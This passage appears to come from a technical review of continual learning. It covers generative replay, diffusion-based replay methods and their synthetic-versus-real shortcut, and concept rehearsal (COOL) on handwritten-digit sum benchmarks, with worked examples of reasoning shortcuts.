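The contrastive term added only 1.4 to 2.6 points. Balance mattered more, and generating new images for every batch mattered most, adding 29 points on SVHN compared with replaying a stored set. A stored set holds only a limited sample of the images the generator can produce, and the next generator learns from that sample. The full method still scored 24 points below training on all the SVHN data at once.

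### Copies of copies

The gap on SVHN comes mainly from the generator, which also learns in sequence and can forget. When the classifier reaches the fifth task, its 0s and 1s come from the fourth generator, which learned them from pictures drawn by the third, and so on back to the first, the only one trained on real 0s and 1s. Suppose each generator spoils 5% of what it copies. Then 81% of the pictures are still good after four generators, but only 38% are after nineteen, which is how many come before the last task in a sequence of 20. Balanced batches don't help, because they fix the number of pictures per class and not their quality. In Li, Dong and Hu's samples, the MNIST digits stayed clear and varied through all five tasks, while the clothes and house numbers gradually lost detail and variety.

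How fast the errors grow depends heavily on the data. Shin and colleagues trained five solvers in sequence on all ten MNIST digits. The first learned from real data, and each later one learned from pictures and labels generated by its predecessor. Accuracy fell only from 98.81% for the first solver to 98.56% for the fifth.

The same kind of chain collapsed on photographs of flowers. In *On the Dangers of Bootstrapping Generation for Continual Learning and Beyond*, Zverev, Koepke and Henriques (2025) trained generators on Flower102, a dataset of 102 kinds of flower, then repeatedly retrained them on their own samples. This was easier than continual learning in one respect, because the generators never had to learn a new class. The samples still drifted until they were as far from the real flowers as CIFAR-10 images are, by a standard measure that compares the features of two sets of images.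 Within a few rounds, a classifier trained on the latest samples did little better than chance on real flowers. The labels drifted faster than the pictures, so a sample could still resemble the dataset in general while showing the wrong kind of flower for its label.

They tested a GAN and a diffusion model, and both failed. They conclude that collapse is inevitable, which is probably too strong in practice, since five rounds on MNIST did almost no harm. But for detailed pictures and long sequences, a generator trained only on its predecessor's output seems to be a poor way to preserve old classes.

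### What diffusion models changed

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps until a picture remains. These models generate detailed photographs much better than the GANs of 2017, which should reduce the error in each copy. But Palma, Jones and colleagues (2026) point out a new source of error in *Trajectory Replay*. Every replayed picture requires running all the steps, small errors add up along the way, and the model then learns them in the next update.

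Their method avoids finished pictures. It uses flow models, close relatives of diffusion models, which learn a velocity: for each half-finished picture *x* at time *t*, the direction in which to change it next. The old model runs from noise only as far as a random intermediate time, and the new model trains to give the same velocity there as the old one. A second part of the loss is ordinary training on the new data. If *b* and *b′* are the old and new velocities, *p* and *p′* say how common *x* is at time *t* on the old and new paths, and *λ* is the weight of the old data, the best solution is

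*v*(*x*) = (*λpb* + (1 − *λ*)*p′b′*) / (*λp* + (1 − *λ*)*p′*)

The new model therefore follows the old velocity where only old pictures pass, the new velocity where only new pictures pass, and an average where both do. It then generates old and new data in the proportions *λ* and 1 − *λ*. With eight old classes and two new ones, *λ* = 0.8 would give the same balance as Li, Dong and Hu's method. Stopping at a random time halves, on average, the computation needed to run the old model. Palma and colleagues report better image generation than with generative replay or distillation when classes arrive in sequence. However, the old model is still the only source of knowledge about the old classes, so its mistakes can pass to the next model.

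Even a large pretrained generator can still forget if it keeps training. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting and Mode Collapse in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Latent Replay* (2025) fine-tuned text-to-image models on one task after another. Without protection against forgetting, a score for how well the images matched their intended content fell by more than 16 points, and images for the early tasks became much less varied.

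### Pretrained generators and the real-or-synthetic shortcut

The other option is to stop retraining the generator. Text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion can generate an image of a motorbike from the word "motorbike". *Class-Incremental Learning using Diffusion Model for Distillation and Replay* (Jodelet, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used one to generate extra images of old classes, which improved existing methods.

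Generated pictures of old classes work badly on their own. In *DiffClass*, Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on four successive tasks of five ImageNet classes each, using pictures from Stable Diffusion for the old classes. It scored 89% on the newest classes and about 50% on each of the three older groups, for an overall accuracy of 59.4%. With real pictures throughout, overall accuracy was 82.7%.

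The classifier learns a shortcut because, during training, every picture of an old class is synthetic and every picture of a new class is real. It can tell old from new by subtle traces of the generator, which are easier to learn than the differences between, say, two breeds of dog. At test time all the pictures are real, so the classifier assigns them to the new classes. The same thing can happen when the generator learned the old classes from the benchmark itself. Zverev and colleagues trained DDGR, a diffusion-based method from 2023, on CIFAR-100 in five tasks and found that a simple linear test on its classifier's features could separate real from generated pictures at least 99.9% of the time.

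DiffClass tries in two ways to keep the classifier from separating old classes from new ones by whether a picture is generated or real. It fine-tunes Stable Diffusion on each task's real pictures through a small add-on module, so that the generated pictures look more like the benchmark's. It also adds a second output that predicts whether a picture is real, and trains the features to make that prediction fail. Because it keeps the module from each task, it doesn't need to train new generators on pictures from earlier ones. This seems to help in long sequences of tasks. On 100 ImageNet classes, its final accuracy was 67.3% with five tasks and 68.7% with 20, while SEED, a method without replay, fell from 58.2% to 45.8%.

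*Breaking the Synthetic-Real Domain Shortcut* (2026) leaves the generator frozen. Its method, DREAM, also generates pictures of the new classes and compares their features with those of real pictures to find the directions in feature space that separate real from synthetic. DREAM subtracts the average difference, then shrinks the features by 80% along the five main directions that remain. On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, raw replay from the frozen generator had an average incremental accuracy of 33.3%. Subtracting the average difference raised it to 41.0%, shrinking the directions to 67.7%, and adding a term that pulls synthetic features towards the class averages of real ones to 69.7%. Removing the five directions entirely, instead of shrinking them, lowered accuracy from 69.7% to 56.9%, presumably because they also carry information about the classes.

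The next table gives the average incremental accuracy, in percent, that the same paper reports for ten tasks. All the classifiers started from random weights.

| Method | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet, 100 classes | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 24.7 | 26.3 | 20.1 |
| SEED (no replay) | 62.0 | 67.6 | 48.8 |
| DiffClass | 68.1 | 73.9 | – |
| DREAM | 69.7 | 76.6 | 52.9 |
| All data at once | 70.5 | 77.1 | 58.6 |

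On the first two datasets, DREAM scored within a percentage point of a model trained on all the data at once. The best method in the comparison that stores real pictures scored 70.0% on CIFAR-100 and 47.8% on Tiny ImageNet.

### Classes the generator already knew

These results are weak evidence about forgetting, though they are impressive for a classifier. A frozen generator that can draw apples and motorbikes could already draw them before the first task, and it can equally well draw the classes of tasks still to come. It did not learn the old classes during the tasks, so drawing them later does not test forgetting. DREAM's classifier also benefits from what the generator learned from a far larger collection of pictures, whereas SEED and the model trained on all the data at once learned only from the benchmark's own pictures.

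*Effective Data Augmentation With Diffusion Models* (2023) raised the objection, about synthetic training data in general, that models trained on internet data have probably seen many examples of the classes in common benchmarks. It tried two remedies. One edits the generator's weights to erase a class, which took two hours per class on one graphics processor, or about 200 hours for all of CIFAR-100. The other needs less computation and leaves the class name out of the generator's input. A fair comparison could also give every method the same generated pictures, or use classes the generator cannot have seen.

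The objection matters less for someone who only wants a working classifier of everyday objects, because it makes sense to use the generator if it can already produce them. But a factory that needs to recognise its own faulty parts would get little from a frozen generator, and would have to fine-tune it on real pictures, as DiffClass does. The objection also applies to DiffClass, though less strongly, because it starts from Stable Diffusion. Without its fine-tuning method, its average accuracy on the 100 ImageNet classes in five tasks fell from 74.9% to 59.7%, so much of its success depended on what it learned from the benchmark's own pictures.

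### Storage and privacy

A generator stays the same size however many pictures it produces, while a replay buffer grows with every picture it stores. *When Generative Replay Meets Evolving Deepfakes* (2025), which trains forged-face detectors on one type of forgery after another, found that replaying more generated pictures steadily improved detection. With 500 replayed pictures per earlier task, the generated pictures were also more varied than stored ones.

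The generator's fixed size can be large, though. Stable Diffusion takes up a few gigabytes, while the whole CIFAR-100 training set takes up only about 150 MB. Generating the pictures also takes time. Generators compare better with stored pictures when the photographs are large, since the 130,000 training pictures of the 100 ImageNet classes would take up about 20 GB uncompressed at the classifier's input size. *DR.WILSS* (2026), which replays Stable Diffusion pictures to train models that label each region of an image, argues that generating is more practical than storing mainly because a new prompt or a small add-on module can adapt the pictures. Some models that predict concepts save space by replaying synthetic feature vectors instead of pictures.

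Privacy was one of the original arguments for generative replay, since the learner can delete the real pictures. Shin and colleagues suggested it for situations where past data cannot be kept. But diffusion models can reproduce pictures from their training data, as *Effective Data Augmentation* notes, so a generator fitted to patients' scans could leak some of them. A frozen generator cannot leak the learner's data, because it never trains on them. DREAM, however, stores written descriptions of the real pictures to use as prompts, with details such as colour, pose, background and action. If the pictures show identifiable people, these descriptions could themselves be sensitive.

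## Concept rehearsal on sums of handwritten digits

The replay methods covered so far store pictures, class labels or scores for those labels. If a model predicts concepts before it gives an answer, the learner can also store those concept predictions and use them for concept rehearsal. Marconato and colleagues call their version COOL, for concept-level continual learning. They tested it on three benchmarks, the simplest of which, MNAdd-Seq, is a sequence of tasks made from sums of handwritten digits.

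### Nine tasks of two sums

Each example in MNAdd-Seq is a pair of digit images, labeled with the sum of the two digits. The sums arrive in increasing order, two per task. The benchmark leaves out 18, which only 9+9 gives. The sums in a task determine which digits can occur in it.

| Task | Sums | Digits that occur | Digits seen for the first time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1 | 0–1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 2, 3 | 0–3 | 2, 3 |
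| 3 | 4, 5 | 0–5 | 4, 5 |
| 4 | 6, 7 | 0–7 | 6, 7 |
| 5 | 8, 9 | 0–9 | 8, 9 |
| 6 | 10, 11 | 1–9 | none |
| 7 | 12, 13 | 3–9 | none |
| 8 | 14, 15 | 5–9 | none |
| 9 | 16, 17 | 7–9 | none |

Every task brings new labels, but only the first five bring new digits, so the sequence is label-incremental throughout and concept-incremental only up to task 5.

During those first five tasks, the old digits keep appearing in the new data, because 0 is also part of 0+8 and 1 of 1+7. The network therefore rehearses them without a replay buffer, although in different proportions. If all pairs are equally common, 0 makes up two thirds of the digits in task 1 and about a tenth in task 5. From task 6 onwards the low digits disappear, starting with 0. By the end of task 9, the new data have contained no 0 for four tasks, so the network can see one again only through a replay buffer.

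### From digit probabilities to a sum

The main model in these experiments is DeepProbLog (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018), which combines neural networks with logical rules. It extends ProbLog, a logic programming language in which each fact can have a probability, by letting a neural network supply those probabilities. For sums of digits, the network takes one picture and outputs a probability for each digit from 0 to 9. The programmer writes the rule that the label is the sum of the two digits.

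The system then calculates the probability of a sum by adding up the probabilities of all the digit pairs that give it:

*P*(*y*) = sum of *p*₁(*i*) × *p*₂(*j*) over all digits *i* and *j* with *i* + *j* = *y*

Here *p*₁(*i*) is the probability that the first picture shows the digit *i*, and *p*₂(*j*) is the probability that the second shows the digit *j*.

Suppose the pictures show a 1 and a 2, so the correct sum is 3. The network gives the first picture a probability of 0.80 of being a 1, 0.15 of being a 7 and 0.05 of being a 2. It gives the second picture 0.70 for 2, 0.20 for 3 and 0.10 for 1. Four pairs add up to 3:

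| Pair | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 + 3 | 0 × 0.20 | 0 |
| 1 + 2 | 0.80 × 0.70 | 0.560 |
| 2 + 1 | 0.05 × 0.10 | 0.005 |
| 3 + 0 | 0 × 0 | 0 |

The probability of the sum 3 is therefore 0.565. The same calculation gives 0.195 for the sum 4 and 0.105 for the sum 9, and the remaining 0.135 goes to the sums 2, 5, 8 and 10.

Training needs only the correct sum, not the digit labels. The loss is minus the logarithm of the correct sum's probability, here −ln 0.565 = 0.57, and gradient descent works backwards through the addition to the digit probabilities. If the probability of a 1 in the first picture rises slightly, the probability of the sum 3 rises by 0.70 times as much, because 0.70 is the probability that the other picture shows a 2. The factor is 0.20 for a 0, 0.10 for a 2, and zero for a 7, since nothing can be added to 7 to make 3. Training therefore pushes the network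 mostly towards reading the first picture as a 1.

The push depends on how the network already reads the digits. If it had read the first picture as a 2 and the second as a 1, the sum would still have been 3, and training would have strengthened the mistake. Other examples usually correct this, since two pictures of a 1 must add up to 2. *LTLZinc* (Lorello, Manginas and colleagues, 2025) notes that ordinary digit addition allows such wrong readings, called reasoning shortcuts, but that a network is fairly unlikely to learn one if it sees enough well-mixed data. Training on two sums at a time does not provide that mix.

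Even so, two neighbouring sums are enough in principle to identify the digits, provided that the network reads each picture separately and gets every sum in the task right. In task 9, the network must read an 8 correctly to get 8+8 = 16. Then 8+9 = 17 determines the 9, and 7+9 = 16 determines the 7. The same reasoning works for every other task, because each contains one even sum, which can be made by adding a digit to itself. MNAdd-Seq is therefore mainly a test of remembering digits.

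Manhaeve and colleagues also apply DeepProbLog to a game with two coins and an urn of red and blue balls, in which the player wins if the ball drawn is red or at least one coin shows heads. The network learns to recognise heads and tails from pictures of the coins, although the training data record only wins and losses. The trained digit network can also serve other tasks. For example, the system can add multi-digit numbers without further training, because the rule for longer numbers uses the same digits.

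### Why the addition step does not forget

The addition rule in DeepProbLog has no weights, so training on sums equal to 16 and 17 cannot change how it combines a 1 and a 2. Marconato and colleagues conclude that only the part of the model that predicts concepts can forget. The rule also covers new sums, so a network that recognizes 5 and 6 correctly can answer 11 before training on any examples of that sum.

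A concept bottleneck model lacks this protection. It also predicts the digits first, but it then computes the sum with a layer that has to learn addition from examples. The layer can represent addition by giving each possible sum *y* of the digits *a* and *b* the score 2*y*(*a* + *b*) − *y*², which is highest when *y* = *a* + *b*. For the digits 1 and 2, the sums 2, 3 and 4 get scores of 8, 9 and 8. But training does not require this solution. When sums of 16 and 17 arrive, training raises the scores of those two sums, and nothing keeps the layer's answers for the other sums correct. Before they arrive, the layer has not been trained to choose them, so perfect digit recognition would not be enough to answer them.

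Much of the forgetting in an image classifier can happen in its last layer. In *Large Scale Incremental Learning*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2019) trained a network on CIFAR-100 in five tasks of 20 classes, using both stored examples and distillation. They then retrained only the last layer on all the data, old and new, and accuracy on the 100 classes went up by 20%. Their method, BiC, makes a much smaller correction. It leaves the scores of the old classes unchanged and adjusts the scores of the new ones with one multiplier and one offset, fitted on a small balanced set of held-out pictures. On 1,000 ImageNet classes in ten tasks, BiC ended 26.5 points ahead of iCaRL.

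Retraining the last layer closed only part of the gap to a network trained on everything at once, so the features had deteriorated too. This problem carries over to DeepProbLog, whose digit network also has a last layer, with one score for each of the ten digits. After several tasks without a 0 or a 1, the network can become biased towards high digits, just as an image classifier becomes biased towards new classes. The fixed rule reduces how much the model can forget, but it can still forget the digits.

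### The COOL loss

COOL keeps a replay buffer of old examples. For each one it stores the two pictures, the correct sum and the digit probabilities that the model gave at an earlier time. While the model trains on a new task, COOL adds two terms to the ordinary loss, averaged over a batch from the buffer:

COOL loss = *α* × KL(current digit probabilities ‖ stored digit probabilities) − *β* × log *P*(correct sum)

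KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. For probabilities *p* and *q*, it is the sum of *p* log(*p*/*q*) over all the possibilities, and it is zero only when the two sets are identical. The numbers *α* and *β* weight the two terms. The *α* term is the concept rehearsal, and the *β* term is ordinary replay, which trains the model to give the right answer on an old example. The structure is similar to that of DER++, with concept predictions in place of label scores.

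The order of the two arguments in the divergence matters. Suppose the stored probabilities for a picture of a 1 are 0.999 for 1 and 0.001 for 9, and that after some training on sums of 16 and 17 the network gives 0.5 to each. The divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.999) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.001) = 2.76 in COOL's order, but only 0.69 in the opposite order. COOL's order heavily penalizes giving probability to a digit that the earlier model had almost ruled out, which is the error that training on a run of high digits encourages.

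Storing concept predictions also constrains the model more than storing labels does, because misread digits can still add up to the right sum. If the model drifts to such a misreading, comparing its output with stored labels or stored sum probabilities won't reveal the change, but the *α* term will. The concept predictions need little extra storage, since two sets of ten probabilities take up far less space than the two pictures.

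COOL's drawback is that it preserves the model's earlier concept predictions even when they are wrong. The *β* term corrects a wrong digit only if that digit makes the sum wrong. COOL therefore depends on the model learning good concepts in the first place. Marconato and colleagues treat this learning as part of the method and allow some concept supervision where needed, but DeepProbLog received none on MNAdd-Seq.

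### What Theorem 2 guarantees

To support the method, Marconato and colleagues prove that if the old model did well on the old tasks, and the concept predictions on those tasks have barely changed since, then the loss on the old tasks stays bounded. A bound of this kind follows in three steps. Here *δ* is the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new models give to any set of digit pairs.

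1. The probability of the correct sum is the total probability of the pairs that give it. Because the rule is fixed, those are the same pairs for both models, so the probability of the correct sum cannot have fallen by more than *δ*.
2. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits this difference: *δ* is at most √(KL/2), where KL is the divergence that COOL penalises.
3. The loss is minus the logarithm of the correct sum's probability. If that probability was *P* before and is *P′* now, the loss has risen by ln(*P*/*P′*), which is at most (*P* − *P′*)/*P′* and therefore at most *δ*/*P′*.

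Averaged over all the examples of the old tasks, this gives

loss now ≤ loss before + *γ* × √(average KL/2)

where *γ* is the largest value of 1/*P′* on any example.

The guarantee is strong for an example the old model handles well. If the old model gave the correct sum a probability of 0.95 and the divergence is 0.005, then *δ* is at most 0.05, so the new probability is at least 0.90 and the loss rises by at most 0.054. With the same divergence, an old probability of 0.10 could halve, raising the loss by 0.69, and an old probability of 0.05 could fall to zero, leaving the loss with no upper limit. The constant *γ* reflects the worst of these cases, so a single old example with a very low likelihood is enough to make *γ* large and loosen the bound for the whole set.

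The argument depends on the rule being fixed. In a concept bottleneck model the last layer can also change, so the loss on old tasks could rise even if the digit predictions stayed the same.

A more practical weakness is that the theorem concerns the average divergence over all past data, but COOL can measure and reduce it only on the examples in its buffer. The digit predictions can overfit the buffer, as the class predictions did in the experiments of Verwimp and colleagues, so they can stay the same on a thousand stored pairs and still drift on an unusually written 3.

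Banayeeanzade and Rostami (2025), in *Hybrid Learners Do Not Forget*, examine the extreme case in which the concept predictions do not change at all. They pretrain a network to break a picture into shapes and the relations between them, such as a red triangle to the right of an orange one, and then freeze it. The system stores one typical arrangement for each new class and labels a picture by finding the stored arrangement that matches best. They prove that this symbolic part forgets nothing as long as the network stays frozen. An ordinary neural network handles the most recent task, and at test time the system uses the task's identity to choose between the two parts.

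They tested it on ten tasks of ten classes each, made from simple drawings. The symbolic part alone averaged 67.2% both just after learning each task and at the end. Experience replay started at 83.4% but finished at 35.0%. The combined system finished at 71.5%, and training on everything at once reached 92.2%. Freezing the concept network therefore avoids forgetting but keeps the achievable score low. It also requires the designer to know in advance which shapes and relations will matter. Freezing is not possible in MNAdd-Seq because the digit network starts untrained and first sees an 8 in task 5. COOL has to let the network keep learning without forgetting what it has already learned.

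### Results on MNAdd-Seq

Marconato and colleagues gave the replay methods a buffer of 1,000 examples, trained for 25 epochs (passes through the data) on each task and repeated each experiment with ten random seeds. The table gives accuracy on the sums, accuracy on the digits and forward transfer, all in percent.

| Model and method | Labels | Concepts | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, plain fine-tuning | 6.9 | 6.7 | 6.2 |
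| DeepProbLog with DER | 68.3 | 81.3 | 44.5 |
| DeepProbLog with COOL | 71.9 | 84.5 | 83.2 |
| Concept bottleneck model with COOL | 38.0 | – | – |

Training on all the tasks at once reached about 96% label accuracy. This is a believable upper limit, since *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (2024) reports 97.2% for DeepProbLog on ordinary digit addition with 30,000 training examples, and 92.2% with 3,000.

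A model that solved the last task perfectly but had completely forgotten the other eight would average 11.1% over the nine. Plain fine-tuning scored lower than that on both the sums and the digits, so the network often failed even on the task it had just trained on. Knowing the rules of addition did not help when nothing else stabilized the digit network.

COOL beats DER by 3.6 points on the labels, but this is weak evidence that it is better, because DER's result is 68.3 ± 9.4. If 9.4 is the standard deviation over the ten seeds, the uncertainty in DER's average alone is about three points, and COOL's average is uncertain too. The gap on the digits is also about three points. On this evidence, someone who cares only about final accuracy on sums has little reason to prefer COOL to DER.

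The two columns are consistent. COOL reads 84.5% of digits correctly. If its errors on the two pictures are independent, it will read both correctly about 71% of the time, and its accuracy on the sums is 71.9%. For DER, the same calculation gives 66%, against an actual 68.3%. Nearly all the wrong sums seem to come from misread digits, as expected when the addition step cannot fail. Occasionally two misread digits cancel out and the sum is still right.

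COOL's clear gain is in forward transfer, where it scored 83.2 and DER scored 44.5. The model with COOL could already answer most of the sums in a pair before it had trained on them. The two methods ended with almost the same accuracy on digits, so the difference must come from earlier in the sequence. DER may keep the old answers stable but leave the network some freedom in how it reaches them. The old sums then remain roughly right, but the next task needs the same digits in other combinations, and any digit whose predicted value has drifted will produce a wrong sum.

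The figure of 83.2 is nevertheless higher than can be explained by simple counting. After task 1 the network has seen only 0 and 1, and of the seven digit pairs in task 2, only 1+1 has no new digits. Such pairs make up 5 of 11 in task 3, 9 of 15 in task 4 and 13 of 19 in task 5. From task 6 on, all the digits are familiar. If all pairs are equally common, a network that reads every familiar digit correctly and every new one wrongly would score about 74% on average, even before subtracting the accuracy of an untrained model. Perhaps the networks guessed some new digits correctly, the pairs were not equally common, or the score was calculated in an unusual way. The comparison with DER is more reliable than the number itself, as long as both scores were calculated the same way.

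COOL's backward transfer was −28.7, which must mean a lot of forgetting, although the paper's reversed formula, taken literally, would make it a gain of 28.7 points on old tasks. Such a gain makes little sense because the model would have averaged under 50% on tasks it had just trained on, after scoring over 80% on them before that training.

The formula's denominator does not seem to match the figures either. Dividing by all nine tasks, as printed, would imply an average accuracy just after learning of 71.9 + 28.7 = 100.6%, which is impossible. Dividing by eight, without the last task, gives 97.4%. On that reading, COOL learned each new task about as well as a model trained on everything at once, so protecting the old digits did not make the new ones harder to learn. Almost all of its 24-point shortfall at the end came from forgetting, which was much worse than Theorem 2 might lead one to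 hope. According to the theorem, either the digit predictions on old pictures changed a good deal during the later tasks despite the penalty, or the constant was so large that the bound allowed such losses.

Both models used COOL, but the concept bottleneck model reached only 38.0% accuracy, about half of DeepProbLog's, even though it received the correct digits for 10% of the training examples and DeepProbLog received none. The gap therefore probably understates the value of DeepProbLog's fixed rule for addition, which the bottleneck model had to learn. Writing in the rules makes sense when they are known and stable, as in arithmetic. For a label such as a bird species, a designer may not have complete enough rules, and the model then has to learn the last step and protect it from forgetting separately.

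### Later tests

No other group appears to have published a test of COOL since 2023. Banayeeanzade and Rostami cite the COOL paper, but they compare their system only with general methods such as experience replay and elastic weight consolidation. The evidence for COOL on digit sums therefore comes from a single set of experiments with one buffer size and one order of tasks.

The benchmark is also small. Lorello and colleagues count MNAdd-Seq among the few benchmarks that combine continual learning with reasoning, and note that it splits its classes into separate groups, which the learner sees one after another in a short sequence. A sum never comes back once its task is over, and nine tasks are too few to show whether the forgetting would level off or continue.

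*Semantic Concept Steering Breaks the Explanation Drift Loop in Continual Learning* (2026) tested a related idea in image classifiers, using maps of the regions that matter for a decision. One version of its method, C³L, is similar in spirit to COOL. It replays old pictures and penalises the classifier if its current map differs from a stored one inside the regions that belong to a concept. On ImageNet-R and a dataset of bird species, however, the best overall results came from training the classifier to rely on the concept regions and applying the stabilising penalty outside them. This combination did better than both plain experience replay and the version that replayed the concept maps alone.

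*Tree of Concepts* (2026), which works with medical records, tests its method by removing one part at a time. Its measure of how consistent the concepts stayed was 0.86 without replay and 0.60 without the loss that trains the concepts. On past data from two datasets, accuracy was 0.71 and 0.46 without replay, and 0.67 and 0.43 without the concept loss, with standard errors of 0.03 to 0.04. In that setting, training the concepts directly did far more than replay to keep their meaning stable, but accuracy was similar whichever of the two was removed. DER and COOL showed a similar pattern on digit sums, where their forward transfer differed greatly but their label accuracy was nearly equal.

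## When replay keeps the wrong concepts: sums of even and odd digits

On MNAdd-Seq, the sums in each task were enough to identify the digits, so the main difficulty was remembering them. Marconato and colleagues built a second benchmark, MNAdd-Shortcut, whose sums do not identify all the digits. A model can misread half of the digits and still get every training sum right, and replaying old sums does not correct the misreadings.

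### Two tasks that never mix

The first task contains only even digits, in four combinations: 0+6 = 6, 4+6 = 10, 2+8 = 10 and 4+8 = 12. The second contains every sum of two odd digits. All the digits in the second task are new, and so are six of its nine sums, which makes the sequence both concept-incremental and label-incremental.

The dataset has 13,800 examples, including 2,800 for validation and 2,000 for testing. A separate out-of-distribution test set has 4,000 examples with digit combinations that never occur in training, such as an odd digit with an even one. A model that recognizes all ten digits correctly can answer these without further training.

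The model is DeepProbLog again. It trained for 100 epochs on each task, and the replay methods had a buffer of 1,000 examples.

### Six readings of four sums

Suppose the network reads every 6 as some digit *k*. To get the four sums right, it must then read the other even digits as follows:

- 0+6 = 6, so it reads a 0 as 6 − *k*.
- 4+6 = 10, so it reads a 4 as 10 − *k*.
- 4+8 = 12, so it reads an 8 as 12 − (10 − *k*) = 2 + *k*.
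- 2+8 = 10, so it reads a 2 as 10 − (2 + *k*) = 8 − *k*.

All of these must be digits from 0 to 9. The reading of 4 requires *k* to be at least 1, and the reading of 0 requires it to be at most 6. That leaves six solutions, and only *k* = 6 is right.

| *k* | 0 read as | 2 read as | 4 read as | 6 read as | 8 read as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (correct) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
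| 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 1 | 3 |

In every wrong row, the readings of 0, 2 and 4 are too high by 6 − *k*, and the readings of 6 and 8 are too low by the same amount. Each training pair has one digit from each group, so the errors cancel.

Marconato and colleagues found that DeepProbLog does learn such readings in practice. It read 4 as 9 (row *k* = 1), an easy mistake for a network because handwritten 4s and 9s look alike. After making this mistake, the network can get the sums right only by reading 6 as 1, 8 as 3, 0 as 5 and 2 as 7.

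The second task identifies the odd digits, since 1+1 = 2 determines the 1, 3+3 = 6 determines the 3, and so on. But no example in either task pairs an odd digit with an even one, so knowing the odd digits does not help identify the even ones. A network could train on all the data from both tasks at once and still end up with any of the six rows.

Annotating one digit would be enough to determine *k*. If the network has to read a 4 as 4, then 10 − *k* = 4, so *k* = 6, which also fixes the other even digits. One well-chosen extra sum would also be enough. Adding 2+4 = 6 to the training data requires (8 − *k*) + (10 − *k*) = 6, which again gives *k* = 6. Adding 0+8 = 8 would not help, because (6 − *k*) + (2 + *k*) is 8 for every *k*.

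### Why replaying labels does not help

The five wrong rows of the table are reasoning shortcuts. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) attributes such shortcuts to the learner seeing only the labels, which are a proxy for the concepts.

Theorem 1 in the 2023 paper states that a model reaches the highest possible likelihood on its training data exactly when, for every example, it gives probability only to concept combinations that the rules allow for that example's label. These combinations need not be the right ones, so label training can leave wrong concepts uncorrected.

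When two images show a 4 and a 6 and the training label is their sum, a network that classifies them as 4 and 6 with certainty gives the sum 10 a probability of 1, so the loss is zero. The loss is also zero if the network classifies them as 9 and 1 with certainty, so minimizing this loss does not correct the error.

Replay adds old examples to the training data, and the theorem applies to them too. When the buffer returns the pair 4+6 with its label 10, a network in the row *k* = 1 reads the pair as 9+1, which also gives 10. Storing the probabilities of the sums, as dark experience replay (DER) does, doesn't help either, because the right reading and the shortcut give the same probabilities. A larger buffer would only add more examples that the shortcut already fits.

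Label replay can also fail to preserve concepts that the model had learned correctly. Suppose a few annotated examples have taught the network to read the even digits correctly in the first task. Every new picture in the second task shows an odd digit, which probably biases the network towards the five odd outputs, much as training on new classes biases an image classifier towards those classes. In the rows *k* = 1, 3 and 5, every even digit has an odd reading. The network can therefore drift to the readings in one of these rows and get both the new and the replayed sums right while using only odd outputs. Marconato and colleagues describe models that learn good concepts for one task and lose them while fitting the next, but they do not trace this corruption to these particular rows.

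COOL's penalty on changes in the digit probabilities counteracts this drift, but it would keep a network in a wrong row too. COOL therefore also trains directly on a few annotated examples when the sums alone do not determine the digits.

### Results

The table gives final accuracy, in percent, on the sums and digits of both tasks and on the sums in the out-of-distribution test. The last row is calculated, and shows what a model would score if it took any of the five shortcuts, read the odd digits correctly and forgot nothing.

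| Method | Concept supervision | Labels | Concepts | Out-of-distribution labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COOL | none | 38.8 | 24.1 | 4.9 |
| COOL | 1% of examples | 67.9 | 77.7 | 53.2 |
| DER++ | 1% of examples | 76.8 | 49.0 | 5.9 |
| Perfectly remembered shortcut | – | 100 | 50 | about 6 |

Without concept supervision, every method failed, including COOL. The shortcut explains only part of this failure. If the two tasks count equally, a concept accuracy of 24.1% means COOL correctly identified at most about 48% of the odd digits, although the second task's sums are enough to identify them. The model must also have learned the second task poorly or forgotten part of it. Its label accuracy was lower than that of a model that had learned a shortcut and retained it.

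With 1% supervision (about 30 annotated examples per task), DER++ was nine points better than COOL on the sums of the two tasks but read only about half of the digits correctly. At most 49% of its pairs can have had both digits right, so at least 28% of all pairs must have had two wrong digits that happened to add up to the right sum. On MNAdd-Seq, by contrast, nearly all correct sums came from correctly read digits.

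DER++'s score on unseen pairs also matches the shortcut. In every wrong row, an odd digit plus an even digit gives a sum off by 6 − *k*. Two even digits give the right sum only if one comes from the group 0, 2, 4 and the other from 6, 8, and the only unseen pairs of that kind are 0+8 and 2+6. These are two of the 36 unseen pairs, or about 6% if all are equally common, and DER++ scored 5.9%.

COOL behaved more like a model that recognizes digits but sometimes gets one wrong. If it recognizes each digit correctly 77.7% of the time and the errors are independent, it should get both right in about 60% of pairs, while it got 53.2% of the unseen sums right. It beat plain DER by about 30 points on the digits and 40 on the unseen sums. Raising the annotated share from 1% to 10% improved its concept accuracy by only about three points.

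A user who compared the two methods by label accuracy on the tasks already seen would choose DER++, which is nearly useless on new combinations of the same digits. Marconato and colleagues also chose every method's settings by label accuracy on validation data, which can be high whether a model has learned the right concepts or a shortcut. Choosing the settings by accuracy on a few annotated digits might have given different results.

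*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) cites the 2023 paper as showing that shortcuts persist in continual learning and call for explicit concept rehearsal. This is accurate but omits that rehearsal preserved useful concepts here only after annotations had helped the model learn them.

### When shortcuts arise

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, a tutorial in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research, collect what researchers have since learned about shortcuts. If each input shows definite concepts and the concepts determine the label, one can count the possible shortcuts:

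number of shortcuts = number of mappings from true to predicted concepts that give the right label for every combination in the training data − 1

MNAdd-Shortcut has six mappings, one of which is correct, so it has five shortcuts. The count depends on the rules, the combinations in the training data, the loss, and the mappings the network can learn.

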